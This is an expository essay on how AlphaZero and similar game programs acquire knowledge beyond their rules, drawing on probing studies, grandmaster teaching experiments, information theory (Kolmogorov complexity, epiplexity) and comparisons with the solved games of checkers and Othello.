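In recorded games from 1400 to 1800, human players nearly always opened with the king's pawn. Their choices widened later, whereas AlphaZero's narrowed as it trained. McGrath and colleagues measure the spread of first moves in bits. For people it rose from 0.33 to 1.87 bits, which is like going from about 1.3 equally likely moves to 3.7. For AlphaZero it fell from 4.32 to 2.86 bits, or from twenty moves to about seven. The comparison is imperfect because the human records mostly come from experts, while AlphaZero's include its weak play early in training.

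Separate AlphaZero training runs also reached different conclusions about the Berlin defence, a reply for Black in the Ruy Lopez opening. Two of four runs gave it a probability of around 90 per cent, and the other two gave it less than 8 per cent and strongly preferred the main alternative. For many years players thought the Berlin slightly worse than that alternative, until Kramnik championed it at the top level. Many now consider the two equally good, so people took many years to find something that the rules had always implied.

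### Human concepts in the network

To test whether AlphaZero's network had learned anything like human chess knowledge, McGrath and colleagues used probes. A probe is a simple formula that predicts a fact about a position, such as whether a player still has both bishops or how safe the king is, from the numbers inside the network. They took concepts from the evaluation code of Stockfish 8 and added 116 of their own. For each concept, they trained a separate probe on each layer of the network at each of many stages of training, using up to 100,000 positions from human games, and tested it on 30,000 others. They also trained probes on the raw board and on an untrained network, to check that the probes were detecting something AlphaZero had learned.

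Many concepts were hard to predict until about 32,000 training steps and then quickly became easier. The researchers also tested which concepts best accounted for the network's evaluations. Material (the pieces each side has left) mattered early, while king safety, threats and mobility became important later. By 128,000 steps, the relative values of the pieces were close to those in chess books.

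Kramnik noticed much the same order when he assessed games between different stages of the program, before he had seen these results. The 16,000-step version evaluated material crudely and lost all 100 games to the 32,000-step version. The 64,000-step version handled king safety better and, in 100 games against the 32,000-step version, won 79 and lost one.

A successful probe shows that the network contains information, but not that it uses it. For example, a Stockfish measure of the balance between different combinations of pieces was easy to read from the early layers, yet had almost no effect on AlphaZero's evaluations. Probes also find only what researchers already know to look for. Most of the patterns that McGrath and colleagues found in the later layers by another method remain unexplained, and they could well include ideas that people have missed.

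### Teaching four grandmasters

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025; preprint 2023) looked for such ideas. They extracted concepts from the program without naming them in advance, then tried to teach them to some of the world's best players.

1. They collected positions from AlphaZero's games in which two late versions of the network, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. These positions were likely to involve something it had learned late.
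2. In each position, AlphaZero's tree search gave a preferred line of play and several worse ones. The researchers looked for a set of weights, most of them zero, that made a weighted sum of the network's internal numbers higher along the preferred line than along the others. (If the plan was to avoid something, the sum had to be lower.) They call this set of weights a concept vector.
3. They tested whether each concept was teachable. They found more positions that fitted the vector and chose an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than a fifth of them. They trained this "student" on some of the positions and tested it on the rest, comparing it with a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts.
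4. They tested whether each remaining concept was new. They tried to reconstruct its vector from patterns that grandmasters' games produce in the network, and then from patterns that AlphaZero's own games produce. They kept the concept only if AlphaZero's patterns gave the smaller error, however many patterns they used. This removed another 27.1 per cent.

The novelty test is objective, but it can't prove that no human ever had the idea. The researchers say that their concepts often resemble familiar ones when put into words, and that the new part may be how AlphaZero combines them or when it applies them.

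In one puzzle, a grandmaster made the natural move of developing a bishop to a good square. AlphaZero first puts the bishop on a different square, where it provokes Black into advancing a pawn, and only then retreats it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakens Black's king, so a few moves later White can give up the queen for only a bishop and a knight and still have the better position. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not advanced.

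The four grandmasters had all held world championship titles. Each tried four puzzles on each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
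| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four improved, but the evidence is weaker than the totals suggest. Scores rose on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. If improvement and decline were equally likely, at least eight of the ten changes would be improvements about 5 per cent of the time. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, and call it statistically significant. That standard error looks too small, because thirteen whole-number changes with this average and split must have a standard error of at least about 0.32. The gain could still be real, but it is much less certain than they report.

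The study also had no control group of grandmasters who studied other positions. The researchers assigned puzzles to the two tests at random, but there were so few puzzles that the later ones may have been easier by chance. The players may also have learned only to expect strange-looking moves, rather than any particular concept. Schut and colleagues acknowledge these problems and describe the result as a proof of concept.

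Even if the players learned only to expect strange moves, that would suggest they had not been searching widely enough. A grandmaster who finds a move because she has stopped dismissing moves of that kind already knew every rule she needed, but had been leaving those moves out of her search.

### Professional Go after superhuman programs

Evidence from Go covers many more players. Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million moves by professionals from 1950 to 2021. They used a superhuman program to compare the estimated chance of winning after each move with the chance after the move the program would have chosen, which required generating 58 billion hypothetical game patterns. Professionals made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs appeared. They also more often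 played moves with no precedent in the records, and such moves became associated with better decisions.

A comparison over time can't establish what caused the change, and the researchers say only that the programs "may have" encouraged players to explore. Using a program to score players who now study with programs is also somewhat circular, because copying its style of play would raise their scores even where that style was bad. But programs of this kind beat the best professionals so reliably that their evaluations are usually a good guide. Some of the improvement may also come from memorising a program's opening moves, but a professional could legally have played those moves in 1950.

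### The objection from memory and time

A sceptic could reply that the comparison is unfair to people and perhaps shows only that machines have more memory and time. A human player can remember only so many positions and has a few hours for a game, while AlphaZero played millions of training games within hours.

AlphaZero's advantage does come largely from the memory and time its search uses, but neither adds anything to the rules of chess. If people had already exhausted what those rules imply, a machine with more of both would have found nothing new. Explaining its advantage this way therefore means accepting that centuries of play had left good moves undiscovered, and that more search could find them. The fourth step of the axiom-ceiling argument assumes the opposite, that a system soon uses up what its assumptions allow.

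More computation is also only part of the explanation. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions per second against Stockfish's 70 million, and won by choosing better positions to examine. AlphaGo Zero's network could also play without looking ahead, by choosing the move it rated most promising. Played this way, it had an Elo rating of 3,055, close to the 3,144 of the AlphaGo version that beat Fan Hui. With search, its rating was 5,185. Training had therefore stored much of what earlier searches found in the network, which could use it without searching again, though most of AlphaGo Zero's advantage over the older program still came from looking ahead.

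People can use the results of someone else's search too. The grandmasters' memories were no better in the final test than in the first, and professional Go players did not start thinking faster when superhuman programs appeared. If their improvement came from studying the programs' moves, they benefited from a search they could never have done themselves.

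## Where the information in the trained network comes from

Training turns millions of random numbers into a network that contains a great deal about chess, although nothing about playing well enters the program from outside. The mathematical versions of the axiom-ceiling argument conclude that the network cannot have gained any information during training. The theorems behind them are correct and apply to AlphaZero, but it is a mistake to read a limit on information as a limit on skill.

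### Processing adds nothing about the source

The data-processing inequality concerns three uncertain quantities in a chain, X → Y → Z, where Z depends on X only through Y. X might be a scene, Y a photograph of it and Z an edited copy of the photograph. Then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

Here I(X; Y) is the mutual information of X and Y, the average number of bits by which knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. An edited copy of a photograph cannot contain more information about the scene than the original did.

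The rules of chess fix the result of perfect play from the opening position, so that result is not random, and as Finzi and colleagues point out, objects that are not random contain no information in Shannon's theory. The inequality then reduces to 0 ≤ 0. It becomes more useful if the position is picked at random. Let Y be the position, X the result of perfect play from it, and Z a player's evaluation of it. X is a win, a draw or a loss, so it carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Given the rules, the position determines the result, so Y already contains all the information about X. The inequality therefore allows Z to contain all of it too, and a perfect player's evaluation does. This is the same limit as deductive closure.

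Zenil and colleagues have a small example of how far below such a limit a learner can be. A list has n entries, all of them 0 except for a single 1 in a random place. The complete list reveals where the 1 is, which is worth log₂ n bits. A learner who can inspect only the first b entries gets, on average,

log₂ n − ((n − b)/n) · log₂(n − b)

For a list of 1,024 entries the total is 10 bits. Inspecting 256 entries yields about 2.8 bits, inspecting 512 yields 5.5, and inspecting all of them yields 10. The list and the amount of information in it stay the same however many entries are inspected.

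They then define accessible information as the most information that any procedure can extract from fixed evidence within a given computing budget. It never decreases as the budget grows, and it cannot exceed the total information in the evidence. A chess player who searches further is like the learner who inspects more of the list.

### An upper bound on the complexity of the weights

A second version of the argument uses Kolmogorov complexity. The complexity K(x) of an object x is the length of the shortest program that outputs x and then stops, however long it takes to run. The choice of programming language changes this length by at most a constant that does not depend on x. If a program f turns x into f(x), then

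K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c

because x and f together describe the output, with a small constant c for joining them. Computation alone therefore cannot make a complex object out of simple ingredients.

AlphaZero's weights are the output of a training program, so that program is a description of the weights. The table gives a rough estimate of how short the program is. Finzi and colleagues put the rules of chess at a few hundred bytes and the network at tens of millions of parameters. The table uses 500 bytes for the rules and 20 million weights for the network, and its figure of 100,000 bytes for the rest of the program is a guess.

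| Item | Assumed size | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Rules of chess | 500 bytes | 4,000 |
| Search, network design, training procedure and settings | 100,000 bytes | 800,000 |
| Random seed | 16 bytes | 128 |
| Whole description | | about 804,000 |
| Weights written out in full | 20 million numbers of 32 bits | 640,000,000 |

On these figures, the complexity of the weights is at most about one eight-hundredth of their size. If the code were ten times as long, the bound would still be about one eightieth. An ordinary file-compression program would not find this short description, and recovering the weights from it would mean running the whole training again. But the bound still holds, so defenders of the axiom-ceiling argument are right that the weights are simple in this sense.

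The estimate assumes that the training run is exactly repeatable. A real run on thousands of chips probably isn't, because small differences in timing change which games enter which batch. Recording these differences could take many bits, perhaps as many as storing the weights directly. Those bits would add to the complexity of the particular network that DeepMind trained, as a longer random seed would.

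The seed is the number from which the program generates its random choices, including the initial weights and the exploration noise. A different seed gives different weights, so specifying one particular network requires the seed. But the seed contains no information about chess, because whoever picks it does so without regard to the game. Training needs variety, but a seed of zero supplies that as well as any other number and takes almost no bits to write down. Silver and colleagues found that separate runs reached similar strength. Chance can tip the network towards one of several roughly equal options, which may be why AlphaZero's training runs differed on the Berlin defence.

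### Ten pounds of axioms

The mathematician Gregory Chaitin, one of the founders of the theory of Kolmogorov complexity, put the argument in terms of weight. In *Gödel's Theorem and Information* (1982), he wanted to be able to say that if someone has "ten pounds of axioms and a twenty-pound theorem", the theorem cannot follow from the axioms.

The theorem behind the slogan is much narrower. Chaitin (1974), in *Information-Theoretic Limitations of Formal Systems*, considered a formal system with n bits of axioms that proves only true statements about complexity. He showed that it cannot prove, of any particular string of digits, that the string's complexity exceeds n + c, where c is a constant that does not depend on the axioms. All but finitely many strings do have a complexity above that limit, so the system misses infinitely many truths of this kind. The proof goes roughly as follows:

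1. Write a program that contains the axioms and derives their consequences one after another. It looks for a theorem of the form "the complexity of s is greater than L", where L is the length of the program itself.
2. If the program finds such a theorem, it prints s and stops.
3. The program needs n bits for the axioms and a fixed number of further bits for everything else, so L is n + c.
4. Suppose it did print some string s. Then a program of length L would have printed a string that no program of length L or less can print. That is a contradiction, so the system has no such theorem.

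The slogan extends this to theorems in general, and whether it is true depends on how one weighs a theorem. It is false if the weight is the complexity of the theorem's text, which is the obvious choice. If s is a string of a million random digits, ordinary arithmetic proves "s = s", and that statement is about as complex as s itself, at more than three million bits, while the axioms of arithmetic fit on a page. The weight of the axioms is not a good measure of their power either, because adding "s = s" to them would make them much heavier without making anything new provable.

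The philosopher Panu Raatikainen argued in 1998 that the limit in Chaitin's theorem depends on the arbitrary coding of programs and does not measure a theory's strength. In 2005 Cristian Calude and Helmut Jürgensen showed that a version of the claim that a system cannot exceed its axioms holds under a different measure. Their measure subtracts a statement's length from its complexity, so "s = s", where s is a long string, scores low because it repeats itself.

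In his 1974 paper, Chaitin made a weaker claim than his slogan, writing only that "there are circumstances" in which people get no more out of a set of axioms than they put in. Who wins from each chess position is a different case, because the exhaustive program that searches every line to the end would eventually compute all these results. Nobody could store a complete list of them, but its complexity is a few thousand bytes at most, little more than that of the rules.

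Chaitin also saw that compact axioms can take a long time to use. Suppose someone learns exactly how many programs shorter than N bits eventually stop. That number takes only N bits to write down, and in principle it reveals which programs stop, because one could run them all side by side until that many have stopped and know that the rest never will. But the deductions would take far too long, and Chaitin concluded that such a perfectly compact axiom "is in fact useless". Mathematicians have to trade the number of bits they assume against the length of their proofs. The rules of chess are a very compact set of assumptions. AlphaZero's weights are more like an enormous stock of extra lemmas, some of them wrong, that let it find good answers quickly.

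### More complexity does not mean more ability

Yudkowsky's reply in his 2008 essay *Complexity and Intelligence* begins with a program that runs an evolutionary tournament. It simulates the evolution of 10⁴⁴ organisms, about as many as have ever lived on Earth by one estimate, and prints the highest scorer. That organism may have very intricate biology, but it has no more Kolmogorov complexity than the program, because the tournament's rules already determine which organism wins. A few million random changes to the organism would greatly increase its complexity but would very probably kill it.

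The argument Yudkowsky is answering draws on the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program ever stops. A solver that gets this right for all programs up to a certain size must itself have about that much complexity. Some people conclude that a closed system cannot improve itself, because it cannot add to its complexity. Yudkowsky replies that a certain amount of complexity may be necessary for an ability but not sufficient for it. He also thinks real solvers would fall far short of the limit. He accepts that a closed system has some limit, but puts it at the level of a simulated civilisation of unimaginable size.

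Chess players of different kinds show how badly complexity predicts skill:

| Player | Kolmogorov complexity | Standard of play |
|---|---|---|
| Program that searches every line to the end | A few thousand bytes at most | Perfect, given unlimited time |
| AlphaZero after training | About 100,000 bytes at most, on the estimate above | Superhuman |
| AlphaZero with weights from 640 million coin tosses | Almost certainly about 80 million bytes | Roughly a beginner's |

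The most complex of these players plays worst. The simplest would play perfectly, but choosing even its first move would take impractically long. Kolmogorov complexity does not measure this difference because it excludes running time.

In 1988 the physicist Charles Bennett proposed a measure called logical depth, which is the time that a nearly shortest program takes to produce an object. A million zeros are shallow because a short program can print them quickly. The results of a million coin tosses are also shallow, because a program that contains the results and copies them out is close to the shortest possible. AlphaZero's weights are presumably deep because the short description in the table takes so long to run, although nobody has ruled out an equally short one that runs much faster.

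Depth does not measure usefulness, however. A program that scrambles a number a trillion times could also produce a deep object, and the result might look like noise to everyone. A measure of usefulness would need to separate the results of computation that a learner can use from those that only look random.

### Epiplexity

Finzi and colleagues propose such a measure, which they call epiplexity, short for epistemic complexity. Suppose a sender wants to transmit a data set in as few bits as possible. She first sends a program that gives a probability to every data set she might have. Then she sends the actual data in a code that uses log₂(1/p) bits for data with probability p. A longer program may predict the data better and so shorten the second part. The program must also run within a time limit T. In symbols:

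P\* = the program P that minimises |P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)], among those that run within time T

S_T(X) = |P\*|

H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P\*(X)]

X is the data, |P| is the length of the program in bits, and E is the average over the data sets that the source could produce. S_T is the epiplexity, the amount of structure that someone with this much computing time can use. H_T is the time-bounded entropy, the part that still looks random to them. For a million coin tosses, S_T is tiny and H_T is a million bits. For a source that only produces 010101… or 101010…, both are tiny.

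The definition is relevant to AlphaZero because of its time limit. Suppose the data pair random chess positions with the results of perfect play. If T is astronomically large, the best program is a short exhaustive search, so the epiplexity is very small and nothing looks random. If T is a few seconds per position, the sender cannot use that program. The best one she can use probably contains a great deal about pawns, exposed kings and trapped pieces, so it is much longer, even though the data are the same.

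Finzi and colleagues resolve their puzzle about AlphaZero in an appendix on emergence (the appearance of complex behaviour from simple rules). They contrast AlphaZero's tens of millions of parameters with the short program for exhaustive search, and conclude that the computation itself produces the information in the network. They argue by analogy with their other examples and did not estimate AlphaZero's epiplexity. The number of parameters would be a poor substitute for that estimate because, as they warn, it can greatly overstate how much a network has learned.

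Their clearest proof concerns randomness. A pseudorandom generator G is a deterministic program that stretches a random seed of k bits into n bits that no fast test can distinguish from coin tosses. Cryptographers believe such programs exist, though nobody has proved it. The output still has a Shannon entropy of only k bits. But for anyone limited to fast programs, meaning those whose running time grows no faster than some power of n,

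H(G(seed)) > n − 2 − nε

S(G(seed)) ≤ c + nε

where ε is the tiny advantage that a fast test may have. If a generator stretches 256 bits into a million, such an observer sees nearly a million bits of randomness and almost nothing to learn. (The theorem is about what happens as k grows, so these numbers are only an illustration.) A deterministic program has therefore created information, in the time-bounded sense.

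That kind of information doesn't help a chess player. Finzi and colleagues prove much less about structure. They show that, under a standard assumption from cryptography, the epiplexity of some sources grows at least as fast as the logarithm of n, which they admit is very modest. The claim that simple computations can create a great deal of learnable structure depends mainly on their experiments.

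### Three rules, eight bits each

The experiments use elementary cellular automata. Each is a row of cells containing 0 or 1, and at each step a cell's new value depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible patterns, so eight bits specify a rule, and there are 256 rules. Finzi and colleagues trained language-model networks to predict what a row of 64 cells becomes after 48 steps.

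Epiplexity was estimated by training a second network on samples from the first and summing the difference between the two networks' predictions at each step. The sum is roughly the length of a code for the second network.

| Rule | New value after 111, 110, 101, 100, 011, 010, 001, 000 | Progress in training | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 | Quickly complete | Low | Low |
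| 30 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | None | High | Low |
| 54 | 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0 | Slow but steady | Medium | High |

Under rule 15, each cell takes the opposite of its left neighbour's value, so after 48 steps the row has moved 48 places to the right. Rule 30 produces what looks like noise. Rule 54 produces a mixture of disorder and moving patterns that collide in regular ways, and the networks kept learning more about it. Rules 30 and 54 differ in only two of their eight entries. The programs that run them have practically the same Kolmogorov complexity and take the same time, yet the networks learned a great deal from rule 54 and nothing from rule 30.

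The results depend on the type of learner, though. An ordinary computer can simulate any of these rules exactly with 64 × 48 = 3,072 table lookups, so even rule 30 is easy for a program that works step by step. The networks had to produce the final row directly. Finzi and colleagues allow for limits on the type of program as well as on time, but "random" here means random to networks of this kind and size.

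In a further experiment with rule 54, some networks predicted the row after 64 steps directly, while others first wrote out the row after every four steps. With little computation, the direct networks did better, and their epiplexity at first rose as they received more. Beyond a certain amount of computation, the step-by-step networks suddenly overtook them, and the estimated epiplexity of the data dropped sharply. Finzi and colleagues think the step-by-step networks had probably learned the simple rule itself. The difference between the direct and step-by-step networks resembles the difference between AlphaZero and exhaustive search, except that searching chess exhaustively would take more computation than anyone could obtain.

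They also trained networks on records of human chess games in two versions, one giving the moves before the final position and the other giving the position first. The games were the same, so the total information was too, but the position-first version had higher epiplexity, probably because the network had to work out how the position could have arisen. After further training on new tasks, networks from both versions solved chess puzzles about equally well, but those that had seen the position first were better at judging which side had the better position. Higher epiplexity did not help on every task, so it is not a measure of skill either.

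### "Created" or "made accessible"

Finzi and colleagues write that computation creates information, while Zenil and colleagues write that it only makes fixed information accessible. Much of this disagreement is about wording. Both groups accept the data-processing inequality and the bound on Kolmogorov complexity, but think these results leave out what a learner with limited computation can do. AlphaZero's training created no information if the word means what the rules imply, but a great deal if it means what a player can use within a few seconds.

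Zenil and colleagues also define a closed system differently from the axiom-ceiling argument. They do not count self-play as closed, because the rules and the winning condition stay fixed outside the network. The program works the same way under either definition.

However, their two measures differ. Accessible information can never exceed the total, and it never falls when more computation is allowed. Epiplexity can exceed the size of the program that generated the data, and it can fall when more computation makes a simpler method feasible. In chess, accessible information is how much a player can find out about the true results, and epiplexity is how much the player's program has to contain to do so. A perfect player with unlimited time could find out all the true results with a program that contains very little.

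The two groups also seem to expect different things from a network that only learns to predict data. Zenil and colleagues consider a model Q whose successor R trains on Q's output. The successor's average error is

H(Q) + D(Q‖R)

The first term is the randomness in Q's output, which R can't change. The second measures how far R's predictions are from Q's, and it is zero when R equals Q. The best possible successor is therefore an exact copy. A successor trained on a limited number of samples may be worse than a copy. If each generation adopts the frequencies in N samples from the one before, the chance that two random outputs differ is multiplied by 1 − 1/N each time, on average. With 100 samples per generation, about 37 per cent of the original chance remains after 100 generations.

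Finzi and colleagues argue that prediction can teach a network more than the source of the data contained. In an example they borrow from Ilya Sutskever, a reader predicting the murderer's name at the end of a detective story has to work it out from the clues, whereas the writer may have picked the murderer first and never had to solve anything. In one of their experiments, a simple program generated sequences of eight symbols from a table of probabilities, and the network received only part of the table. The network learned to infer the missing part from the sequence, an inference the program never made.

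These claims are compatible because a network can match its source's predictions exactly and still contain methods that the source lacked. Zenil and colleagues accept that networks can learn algorithms, and the disagreement is over how far this goes. They hold that sustained self-improvement needs explicit candidate explanations and an independent test of them. They also deny that training on prediction alone makes a language model approximate Solomonoff induction, an ideal method that averages the predictions of all programs and gives more weight to shorter ones.

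To test this, they had 26 language models predict digits generated by a known class of programs. A mixture that gives a weight of one tenth to a simple predictor can't fall more than log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, behind it. After 24 digits, the best model was 4.5 bits behind such a predictor and the median model was 36.5 bits behind. Three models later settled at 7 to 13 bits behind, which would fit a mixture that gave the predictor a smaller weight, while others kept falling further behind. These results are evidence against a close match with the ideal method, but they don't measure how much useful structure the models had learned.

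AlphaZero cannot settle this disagreement, because the tree search and the rules of the game also shape the data its network trains on, so the network is not just copying its own output.

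## What the search costs

The surest way to work out everything a game's rules imply is to solve the game, which means proving what happens when neither player makes a mistake. Researchers have done this for checkers and Othello, but not for chess or Go. We can judge how much computation AlphaZero needed to become superhuman by comparing it with the amount those proofs took.

### The size of the games

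In 2021 the computer scientist John Tromp estimated the number of legal chess positions by sampling, a method he explains in the forum post *The number of legal chess positions is ~ 4.8 × 10^44* (Tromp, 2025). He built a numbered list of about 8.7 × 10⁴⁵ positions that includes every legal one, and drew two million at random. For each, he and other volunteers either found a game that reaches the position or proved that none exists. About 5.5 per cent were legal, which implies a total of about 4.8 × 10⁴⁴ legal positions, with a sampling error of less than 1 per cent.

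Few of these would come up in a sensible game. In another forum discussion, *On the number of chess positions*, Tromp accepts that the vast majority "look weird", and says the same of positions with no promoted pawns. Gourion, a mathematician at Avignon, proved that there are fewer than 4 × 10³⁷ legal arrangements of the pieces without promotions.

Go is much larger. In *Combinatorics of Go*, Tromp and Farnebäck (2016) worked out the exact number of legal positions on the full board. It is about 2.08 × 10¹⁷⁰, according to *John Tromp*, a page on a chess programming wiki.

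### Solving checkers and Othello

Game researchers distinguish three levels of solution.

- A game is ultra-weakly solved if someone has proved the result from the opening position but may not know how to achieve it. In Hex, two players take turns placing stones and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. The first player can always win, but on large boards nobody knows how.
- It is weakly solved if there is also a practical strategy that achieves the result from the opening position.
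- It is strongly solved if the result is available for every position that can arise, as in the table for the heap of counters.

A weak solution takes much less computation than a strong one because, like the proof of a forced win, it needs only one good move for each of a player's own turns. If each player has b moves to choose from and the game lasts d moves, a complete search covers about bᵈ lines. In the best case, alpha-beta search covers only about the square root of that number.

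Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007), in *Checkers Is Solved*, weakly solved checkers, which has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions. They calculated that even a perfectly efficient alpha-beta search would have to examine about 10²¹ positions, on optimistic assumptions, because the same position can occur in many lines. They therefore worked backward from the end of the game as well as forward from the opening. Starting in 1989, they computed the result of every position with one piece, then two, and eventually all 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer. The forward search could then stop following a line when it reached a position in this database.

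The forward search examined roughly 10¹⁴ positions, and the proof showed that checkers is a draw. More than 200 processors worked on the problem at the peak in 1992, and about 50 computers ran continuously in the final year. The eight-piece database took seven years to compute the first time, but only a month in 2001 on newer machines.

Takizawa (2023), in *Othello is Solved*, did the same for Othello, which has about 10²⁸ positions. He listed the 2,958,551 positions that can arise after ten moves, treating mirror images as the same, and picked out 2,587 whose results would be enough to settle the game. To prove those results, he had to solve about 1.5 billion positions from later in the game. His program examined 1.5 × 10¹⁸ positions in all and proved that Othello is also a draw. At the speed he reports, the search would take a single three-gigahertz processor core about 1,300 years.

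Takizawa's program never loses, but it may fail to punish an opponent's blunder, since a weak solution doesn't have to. He suggested the term "semi-strong" for a solution that always plays the best move. *Semi-Strongly solved* (2024) applies the idea to six-by-six Othello, using one workstation.

Both proofs made some use of human games. Schaeffer and colleagues started their search along a line of play from the checkers literature, which they call an important but not essential saving. When several Othello positions looked equally good for the proof, Takizawa preferred those that often appeared in a database of 61,549 human games.

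Much of the computation in the Othello proof went into positions where one side already seemed clearly ahead. Takizawa could not skip them, because a proof has to refute bad moves as well as good ones. A player who only needs to win can ignore most bad moves, which is one reason becoming superhuman can take so much less computation than solving a game.

### How much of chess AlphaZero examined

Each of AlphaZero's simulations evaluates at most one new position, so the total for its chess training is roughly

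games × moves per game × simulations per move = 44 million × 90 × 800 ≈ 3.2 trillion

The figure of 90 moves, counting each player's moves separately, is an inference, because Silver and colleagues do not give an average game length. They report that a search of 800 simulations took 40 milliseconds. If each of the 5,000 chips ran one search at a time for nine hours, together they completed about four billion searches, or 92 per game.

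AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its three-day run. It used 1,600 simulations per move, according to course slides from Rose-Hulman (2024). If games averaged 200 moves, it ran about 1.6 trillion simulations in total.

| Game | Legal positions | Positions examined, counting repeats | Ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | 5 × 10²⁰ | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | 1 in 4 million | Proof of a draw |
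| Othello | 10²⁸ | 1.5 × 10¹⁸ | 1 in 7 billion | Proof of a draw |
| Chess (AlphaZero) | 4.8 × 10⁴⁴ | 3 × 10¹² | 1 in 10³² | Superhuman play |
| Go (AlphaGo Zero, three days) | 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ | 1.6 × 10¹² | 1 in 10¹⁵⁸ | Superhuman play |

Chess has about 10²⁴ times as many positions as checkers, yet AlphaZero examined only about a fortieth as many positions as the checkers proof did. Even under Gourion's limit on the number of positions in chess without promotions, it examined at most about one in every 10²⁵ positions. Doubling the assumed game length would only double the number examined, which hardly matters on this scale.

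At 70 million positions per second, Stockfish could examine 3.2 trillion in about thirteen hours. AlphaZero used far more computation on each position, but its evaluations improved with training.

### Why so few positions are enough

A table of the positions AlphaZero had examined would be of little use in a match, because most games would soon reach a position that wasn't in it. The network can evaluate any position because it uses the same weights for all of them. When training lowers its evaluation of one position with an exposed king, it tends to lower its evaluations of similar positions too. Plaat describes this as the difference between methods that travel through the positions of a game and methods that learn features from examples.

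The network can't simply have memorised its training games. They contained about four billion positions, but training used fewer than three billion, counting repeats, so the average position was used less than once.

AlphaZero's sample was also far from random. It mostly consisted of positions that arise when both sides are trying to win, and some of these arise much more often than others. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, counted how often each position occurred when small AlphaZero-style programs played Connect Four and Pentago. The counts followed Zipf's law, a pattern familiar from the frequencies of words:

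frequency of the n-th most common position ∝ 1/nᵅ

The exponent α was between about 0.8 and 1. If it is exactly 1 and a billion different positions occur, the most common million make up about two thirds of all occurrences. A learner that handles those million well is therefore well prepared for most of the positions it will meet. Games between players who choose moves at random show much the same pattern, so the pattern comes mainly from the way games branch, with many passing through the same few early positions before they separate.

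Neumann and Gros also compared the networks' evaluations of Connect Four positions with the results of perfect play. The networks were generally most accurate on the most common positions, which also take an alpha-beta solver longest because they come early and have the most possible continuations. Connect Four is a small game that researchers have already solved, so this pattern may not carry over fully to chess.

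### Playing without looking ahead

Without search, AlphaGo Zero's rating fell from 5,185 to 3,055. On the Elo scale, a player who is D points weaker has an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

With D = 2,130, the network without search would score about one point in 210,000 games. Nobody could test that directly, and the formula may not be reliable over such a large gap, but search clearly gives a huge advantage. The network alone also rated well below the AlphaGo version that beat Lee Sedol, which was rated 3,739.

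Training requires an enormous amount of search before any match begins. In its 2018 match, AlphaZero examined about 60,000 chess positions per second, according to DeepMind's *AlphaZero shedding new light on chess shogi and Go*. At that speed, the 3.2 trillion evaluations in its training would take twenty months. But this computation is done only once, and every later game benefits from it.

Ruoss and colleagues took this further in 2024 with a chess network that plays without any search. They trained it on positions from human games that Stockfish had evaluated, so it learned from a great deal of search Stockfish had already done. In one of their experiments, which Neumann and Gros describe, networks solved more chess puzzles when training used all positions equally often rather than as often as they occur in human games. Training mostly on common positions is evidently not enough for puzzles,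 which tend to be unusual.

### Hex on seven sizes of board

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) studied how the compute needed to learn a game grows with the game's size. Jones used Hex because its board can be any size, while chess has only one standard size. He trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero's method on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. The smallest network had one layer with one neuron, and the largest had eight layers of 1,024 neurons each.

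During training, Jones saved 2,800 versions of these networks. On each board size, every version played every other version 1,024 times, for a total of about 700 million games. The best versions also played MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards up to 9 × 9, so that he could set perfect play at zero on the rating scale. All the training took the equivalent of about 500 hours on one gaming graphics processor.

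Each run started at random play, improved and then levelled off. Jones took the best rating that any network achieved for each amount of computation, and found that these best ratings rose steadily until they reached perfect play. On the rising part, they follow

rating = 510 × log₁₀ C − 430 × n − 4,400

where C is the number of arithmetic operations in training and n is the width of the board. For example, 10¹⁵ operations on a 9 × 9 board give 7,650 − 3,870 − 4,400 = −620, and ten times as many give −110, close to perfect play.

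Every tenfold increase in computation therefore adds about 500 points, and doubling it adds about 150, enough to win roughly two games in three. Jones points out that a very simple game gives the same odds. Each player draws as many random numbers as their computation allows, and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws as the opponent wins exactly two times in three. He wonders whether the number of strategies a Hex player has may also be proportional to its computation, but treats the match as a coincidence until someone finds it in other games.

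Reaching perfect play took about seven times as much computation for each step up in board width. The number of possible positions grew far faster. This table compares the computation from Jones's formula with the number of ways to leave each point empty or put a black or white stone on it, including some arrangements that could not occur in a real game.

| Board | Arrangements of stones | Operations to reach perfect play |
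|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 2 × 10⁴ | 1.4 × 10¹¹ |
| 5 × 5 | 8 × 10¹¹ | 7 × 10¹² |
| 7 × 7 | 2 × 10²³ | 3 × 10¹⁴ |
| 9 × 9 | 4 × 10³⁸ | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ |

The computation needed to learn Hex by this method doesn't depend in any simple way on the number of possible arrangements of the board. Going from 8 × 8 to 9 × 9 multiplied the arrangements by 129 million but the computation by only seven. Training used millions of operations per arrangement on the smallest board, while on the largest there were more than 10²² arrangements per operation.

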